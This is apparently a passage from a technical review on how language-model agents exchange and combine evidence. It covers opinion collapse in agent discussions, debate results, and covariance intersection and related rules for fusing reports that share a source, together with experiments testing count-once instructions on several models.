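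On questions without a correct answer, discussion can remove the variety of opinion that makes a group useful. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had 25 agents with different assigned opinions discuss contested topics for ten rounds. In 98 of 108 runs, the group's opinions varied less at the end than those of the same agents working alone. The agents working alone also lost 44% of their initial variation on average, so comparing opinions only before and after discussion would overstate its effect.

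Like the simulated people in Bouttier and colleagues' social networks, the groups became more extreme rather than settling on a compromise. In 53 runs, every agent with an opinion ended on the same side.

Fadel and colleagues tried three remedies. The most effective merged near-identical arguments, hid who had made them, and told agents that the number of arguments was not a reason to change their minds. An agent could change its position only if it moved in the same direction whichever side's arguments it read first. None of the remedies prevented the loss of variety, and they mostly delayed it by about one round. Giving agents different roles may not help much either. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) found in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* that role labels barely affected consensus, while using differently trained models changed it considerably.

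Other agents rarely change their minds. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions and varied the tone of the discussion. With friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% with hostile instructions. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, an agent's final choice was the same as its first.

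Qian's agents may have been more stable because most were newer or larger models than the ones Fadel and colleagues used. They could also see their initial answers, which Kumaran and colleagues found makes a model less likely to change its answer. Either way, friendly replies are weak evidence that an agent has been persuaded, and still weaker evidence that its answer is right.

### When an exchange helps

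Agents can learn from each other when they hold different evidence. If one agent has the report that the firm is short of cash and is 0.75 confident in the shortage, and another has only the supplier's e-mail and is 0.65 confident, sharing this evidence should raise both agents' confidence to 0.85.

A second exchange should not change either agent's confidence. But if the agents share only their confidence, and each treats the other's 0.85 as independent evidence, both will move to 0.97. If they share the report and the e-mail instead, each can recognise evidence it already has and avoid counting it again, however often they repeat the exchange.

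*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) starts from much the same condition as Bara, that messages can help a judge only if they contain information about the answer that the judge doesn't already have. Agents that compete to persuade the judge may provide none, because each benefits from winning whether or not it is right. Agents that seek consensus may drop the most informative disagreements.

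Chen and colleagues tested pairs of different models on finding errors in another model's work. The two models often missed different errors, so a perfect combination of their judgements would have made 18% to 77% fewer mistakes than the better model alone. Competitive debate did much worse than the better model for most pairs, and consensus-seeking debate did slightly worse on average. The researchers then asked each agent to supply evidence the other had missed and accept its correct points, and they checked quotations against the original text. This was the only form of debate that beat the better model on average.

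Evidence differs most clearly when one side can read something the other can't. Qian reports a 2024 finding by Kenton and colleagues that debate helped a judge answer questions about an article only the debaters could see. On tasks where the judge and debaters had the same access, the results were mixed.

Messages between agents can introduce errors even when they help on average. *Social Circuits Behind Multi-Agent Echo Chambers* (Meng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 5.7% of messages to the model Qwen3-4B corrected a wrong answer and 1.2% turned a right answer into a wrong one. Messages raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy but lowered Gemma-3-4B's. Meng and colleagues also trained a system to choose which messages an agent should use, based partly on how each message changed the model's internal activity. On questions that required combining facts from several documents,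 the system's accuracy was 11% to 31% higher than the best competing method's.

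## Rules for fusing reports that share a source

Engineers dealt with shared evidence in sensor networks long before language models. In a network of radars or self-driving cars, an estimate can travel from one station to another and come back looking like a new measurement. Engineers call this "data incest". *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) traces it to loops in how agents exchange information, where two paths lead from an agent back to the same agent at a later time.

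Suppose station A locates an aircraft with a typical error of 10 metres (a variance of 100). It sends the estimate to station B, which has no measurement of its own and sends it back. If A treats the returned estimate as independent, the calculated variance falls to 50. The variance halves again with each round trip, so after ten round trips A calculates a typical error of about 30 centimetres, even though neither station has taken a new measurement.

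One remedy is to work out what each estimate has already contributed. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, do this for online ratings, where people see earlier ratings before posting their own. Their algorithm removes the reused information, but only if the network's shape meets certain conditions. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, point out that tracking which sensor supplied what quickly becomes impossible when many vehicles exchange estimates.

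### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a rule in 1997 that needs no such record. Suppose two estimates of the same quantity, x₁ and x₂, have variances V₁ and V₂. If their errors are independent, the variance V of the best combination is given by

1/V = 1/V₁ + 1/V₂.

Covariance intersection uses a weighted average instead of a sum:

1/V = ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂

x = V × (ω × x₁/V₁ + (1 − ω) × x₂/V₂).

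The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and users normally choose the value that minimizes V. In the aircraft example, V₁ and V₂ are both 100, so V is 100 for any weight, and the returning estimate changes nothing on any lap.

For a single quantity, the rule never gives a smaller variance than the better of the two estimates. With variances of 1 and 4, for example, the best ω is 1, which simply ignores the less precise estimate. The rule is more useful when each estimate is precise about something different. Suppose one station locates a vehicle to within 1 metre east to west and 2 metres north to south, and another station does the reverse. The first places it 10 metres east and 20 metres north of a landmark, and the second places it 12.5 metres east and 22.5 metres north. By symmetry the best ω is one half, so for the east-west position

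1/V = 0.5/1 + 0.5/4 = 0.625, and V = 1.6

x = 1.6 × (0.5 × 10/1 + 0.5 × 12.5/4) = 10.5.

The same calculation puts the vehicle 22 metres north, also with a variance of 1.6. Treating the estimates as independent gives the same position but a variance of 0.8. When ω is one half, covariance intersection gives the same result as doubling both variances and then assuming independence.

The true variance of the combined east-west position is 0.8 + 0.64ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two stations' errors, so it can be as high as 1.44. The figure of 0.8 is too low whenever the errors are positively correlated, but 1.6 is always high enough.

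This safety holds for any estimates, because the square of a weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the squares. If the two errors are e₁ and e₂, the error of the combination is a weighted average of V × e₁/V₁ and V × e₂/V₂, with weights ω and 1 − ω. Its average square is therefore at most

V² × (ω/V₁ + (1 − ω)/V₂) = V² × 1/V = V.

This argument doesn't use the correlation, but it does require that V₁ and V₂ not understate the errors in the estimates. Covariance intersection therefore can't correct an estimate that was already overconfident before fusion.

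If the two stations' errors are in fact independent, this method's calculated variance of 1.6 is twice what it should be. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the results pessimistic because the method can't use independent information. Some loss of information is unavoidable, though. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no other rule of this kind gives a better guaranteed bound for two estimates with completely unknown correlation. A better bound may exist for three or more estimates.

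For a yes-or-no claim, the closest equivalent is to average the logarithms of the odds instead of adding up the evidence. If belief A (the firm is short of cash) starts at even odds, two copies of a 3-to-1 report leave it at odds of 3, or a probability of 0.75. But two independent 3-to-1 reports also leave it at 0.75. The supplier's e-mail, which favours A by 1.86 to 1, can't raise A to the correct 0.85 either, because an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers.

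### Other idempotent rules

Covariance intersection and the cautious rule are both idempotent, meaning that adding an exact copy of a report changes nothing. Thierry Denœux proposed the cautious rule in 2008 for evidence that may overlap. It uses belief functions, which can leave some weight uncommitted instead of dividing it all between a claim and its negation. Suppose two reports each commit a weight of 0.5 to the claim that the firm is short of cash and leave 0.5 uncommitted. The usual rule for independent evidence multiplies the uncommitted weights to get 0.25, so the claim's weight rises to 0.75. In this simple case, the cautious rule keeps the smaller of the uncommitted weights, so the claim's weight stays at 0.5 whether the second report is a copy or an independent report of the same strength.

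A later method, split covariance intersection, allows for unknown correlation only in the part of the error that two estimates might share. In the earlier example, a document's figure for a firm's cash is typically wrong by £3 million, and two agents each typically misread it by £4 million. The variances are 9 and 16. With ω at one half, the method doubles the 9 but not the 16, so each estimate has a variance of 34 and the combination has a variance of 17. This gives a typical error of £4.1 million, the correct figure for two readers of one document. Ordinary covariance intersection gives £5 million, and assuming independence gives £3.5 million. Using the split method requires knowing how much of the error could be shared, but not the correlation itself.

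### An exact test of counting each source once

Telling a language model to count each source once gives it an idempotent rule in words. Krishna and colleagues apply much the same idea in their prompt for grouping medical reports, as do Li and colleagues, who pass on one record per memory family. Shao and colleagues tested such an instruction on artificial cases where they could calculate the correct probability exactly.

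Each case has a hidden state that is either yes or no, with a prior probability of yes of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. Two sources form independent views of the state, and each source then issues three reports of its view. Some reports are reversed by mistake, independently of one another. Each report is right with probability 0.65. The researchers varied only the dependence, which is the correlation in correctness between two reports from the same source.

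| Dependence | Chance that the source is right | Chance that a report reverses its view | Worth of a second agreeing report | Worth of a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last two columns use one independent report as the unit. Adding 1 for the first report gives the totals mentioned earlier (3, 1.70, 1.27 and 1). At zero dependence, the source is always right and all errors occur in the reporting, so its three reports count as much as three independent ones. At full dependence, the reports only repeat the source's view.

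One of the researchers' cases has a dependence of 0.3 and a prior of 0.50. One source's reports all say yes, while the other's say yes, no and yes. To find the likelihood ratio for the first source, add up the two ways its reports could arise, with the source right or wrong:

- if the state is yes: 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387
- if the state is no: 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

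The ratio is 2.87. For the divided source, the no cancels one yes, leaving the weight of one report, 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 5.33, or a probability of 0.84.

Counting all six reports as independent gives 0.92. Using only the earliest report from each source gives 0.78, but would have given 0.50 if the divided source's "no" had come first. Counting each source's majority view once gives 0.78 whatever order the reports arrive in.

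Shao and colleagues scored each rule by the squared difference between its probability and the correct one, averaged over all possible cases:

| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Earliest report from each source | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Majority view of each source | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |

Counting only the earliest report does better than counting every report at the two higher levels of dependence and worse at the two lower ones. The majority rule also counts each source once, but at zero dependence its shortfall relative to counting every report is less than half that of the earliest-report rule, because it doesn't discard two reports unread.

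### What the instruction did to four models

The researchers gave 2,976 of these cases to two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The prompt explained how the reports arose and included all the probabilities, so a model could in principle calculate the exact answer. Each model answered every case with and without an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source, and to count it only once. The table shows the average squared error without the instruction, then with it.

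| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sol | 0.000, 0.044 | 0.000, 0.023 | 0.000, 0.012 | 0.000, 0.000 |
| Haiku | 0.014, 0.043 | 0.019, 0.025 | 0.022, 0.013 | 0.031, 0.001 |
| Luna | 0.079, 0.065 | 0.047, 0.045 | 0.043, 0.038 | 0.029, 0.026 |

Opus and Sol were almost perfect without help. With the instruction, they matched the earliest-report rule to within 0.001 in every case, so their answers had all of that rule's error. At zero dependence, their error rose by 0.044. If they had used their probabilities to choose between yes and no, the instruction would have caused about 7 more wrong choices in every 100 cases.

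The instruction is meant for models like Haiku. Without it, Haiku gave three agreeing reports from one source a weight of 2.9 at full dependence, when the correct weight was 1. The instruction made Haiku less accurate at the two lower levels of dependence and more accurate at the two higher ones. Haiku followed it about equally well at the lowest and highest levels, so measuring compliance alone would not have shown when the instruction reduced accuracy.

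Luna improved for a different reason. Its most common answer was the prior probability, as if there were no reports, so it was undercounting evidence. At zero dependence it matched the earliest-report rule in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer equaled the prior. The instruction reduced its error at this level by 0.014, apparently by prompting it to use the reports a little more. At the other three levels, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

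A gentler note said that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The largest loss it caused any of these models was 0.0002, but it reduced Haiku's error at full dependence by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the stricter instruction.

Arranging the reports under source headings had little effect on the four models' average error, but it had opposite effects on two older open-weight models. At full dependence, the headings cut Qwen2.5-32B's error from 0.097 to 0.062 and nearly doubled Gemma-3-27B's, from 0.084 to 0.166.

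In another test, the researchers replaced one report with a copy or rewording of an earlier report from the same source, labelled with the original's number. Opus and Sol gave the copy and the rewording almost the same weight, and responded correctly when a new report replaced them. Haiku's response to the new report was 1.2 to 2.8 times as large as it should have been. The labels made this task easier than recognising an unlabelled rewording, which both the text detector of Metales and colleagues and Bara's filter failed to catch.

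### Withholding the dependence

Few agents know the correlation between two reports, let alone the chance that each source is right. Shao and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with a prompt that described the dependence only as low, moderate, high or very high. The prompt still gave the prior and the 0.65 reliability.

When they had the figures, Opus and Sol both came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in all 998 cases. Without them, Opus did so in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Missing the exact answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, since they no longer had enough information to calculate it.

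Their discounts were still sensible. At a dependence of 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 and Sol gave them 1.71, compared with the exact 1.70. At 0.6, the weights were 1.36 and 1.23, compared with the exact 1.27. Haiku's weight barely changed between the two levels, from 2.28 to 2.20.

The researchers didn't repeat the count-once instruction under these conditions, so the loss of 0.044 shows only how much the instruction hurts a model that can already calculate the right answer. The instruction could help or hurt the same model when it has to guess how closely two news stories are related. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers ran the second version later and sent Opus's and Haiku's requests through a different service.

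Small changes in wording can also matter. When the researchers told the models to answer without showing their reasoning, Haiku's nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Its average reply shrank from 189 tokens (short pieces of text) to 15, which suggests it had been relying on written calculation.

### Discounting blocks of related sources

Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes leaving the final calculation to a formula. A language model reads each source separately and records its conclusion, and software then adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios. Sources with a common origin, such as the same author or document, go into a block. If a block has n sources, the software multiplies its total by

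1/(1 + ρ × (n − 1)),

where ρ is the average correlation between the readings in a block once the facts have been taken into account. This is the effective-number formula from the previous section, applied to evidence for a claim.

In the example with a dependence of 0.3, each source's three reports form a block, and the multiplier is 1/1.6, or 0.625. As before, the three agreeing reports count as 1.88 independent ones instead of 1.70. The two yeses and one no count as 0.625 of a report instead of 1. The two errors partly cancel, and the final probability is 0.82, compared with the correct 0.84.

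The formula also prevents an agent from counting the same lack of support more than once. In one of Wu's examples, a label has a prior probability of 0.20. A reader finds support for the label in 90% of sources when it is right and in 20% when it is wrong. If two of three sources support the label, its probability is 0.39. If two of six do, its probability is 0.001, because each source without support counts against it. But if the four sources without support are copies of one document, they should count against the label only once. As ρ approaches 1 for that block, the probability returns to 0.39.

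Wu presents the discount as an approximation that is exact only when ρ is 0 or approaches 1. The system that produced the paper's results used hand-set weights instead, so the paper doesn't test the discount, the method of forming blocks or any estimate of ρ. A poorly chosen discount can also give the evidence too little weight. One rule that Shao and colleagues examined multiplied every report's weight by one fifth, whatever the dependence, so three agreeing reports together counted for less than a single report at full weight.

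### Training models to use lineage

In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train language models to make the adjustment themselves. They used artificial yes-or-no questions, with reports that each either introduced a new observation or relayed an earlier one. The prompt identified the relayed reports and linked each to the report it came from.

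The researchers calculated the correct answers by counting each observation once, however many reports repeated it. They also gave each source a track record, because two observations from one source can still be related. Suppose a source has been right three times and wrong once. If all levels of reliability were equally likely beforehand, its next observation has a likelihood ratio of 2. Two agreeing observations have a combined ratio of 3.33 rather than 4, because if the source is less reliable than its record suggests, both are weaker evidence. An agent should therefore keep the second observation but discount it slightly.

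The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, with both ordinary training and the new method. Ordinary training gave the models the correct probability for individual sets of reports. The new method also gave them rules for how answers to related sets should compare. Adding a relay should leave the answer unchanged, and adding a new observation should change it by the same amount however many relays came before.

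They then added eight relays in a row, each quoting the model's own previous answer. After ordinary training, Qwen's log-odds moved by an average of 1.01, enough to move a probability of 0.75 up to 0.89 or down to 0.52. After the new training, they moved by an average of 0.09, enough to move 0.75 only to 0.77 or 0.73. Phi-4-mini improved by a similar proportion.

A model could achieve this by ignoring every new report, so the researchers compared pairs of reports with the same author and stated result. In each pair, one report was a relay and the other was a new observation. After ordinary training, the models barely distinguished between them. The new training raised the difference in the models' responses to a little over three-quarters of the correct size.

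In a simulated exchange with people, the model's confidence determined how many times its claims came back to it. The new training reduced the resulting drift and errors by 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure. No people took part, and the researchers set the rule for how often claims returned.

The method also depends on complete and correct lineage. When the lineage is available in a structured form, an agent may not need a trained model. Huang and colleagues report that a simple program could calculate the correct answers from the prompts alone. Training would be more valuable if it carried over to untidy notes, where the lineage is partly missing or buried in the text, but the experiments didn't test this.

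### When to drop, discount or keep a related report

An agent loses nothing by giving zero weight to a report it knows is a copy, rewording or summary of evidence it has already counted. When updating a belief, it can also ignore any part of its confidence in another belief that came from the one being updated. It may still need to keep the text of the repeated report, which could contain a detail or hedge that the other version left out.

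A shared source name is not enough reason to drop a report, because the reports' errors may still be independent. In the cases that Shao and colleagues constructed, using only the earliest report when the errors were independent led to a loss of 0.045, while counting every report when the errors were fully shared led to a loss of 0.030. An agent that reads three separate measurements from a reliable laboratory may therefore do more harm by discarding two than by counting all three.

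Most related reports fall between these extremes and should be discounted. The errors of the two journalists who relied on one analyst have a correlation of 0.57. The block formula uses this correlation to give a probability of 0.75, close to the correct 0.74.

If an agent can't estimate the correlation, one vote per source is a reasonable default, provided the vote reflects everything the source reported. The majority rule's worst result in the table above was 0.019, lower than the worst result for either other rule. Those figures apply to two sources with three fairly weak reports each. Where overconfidence could be dangerous, as in navigation, covariance intersection gives a firmer guarantee but loses more information.

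When a language model weighs the reports, the developer should test an instruction on that model before adopting it. The developer can do this without knowing how the reports depend on each other, by asking questions with known answers, with and without the instruction, and comparing the Brier scores. In the study by Shao and colleagues, all 14,400 requests cost between $0.43 and $80 per model, and this comparison would need fewer than half as many.
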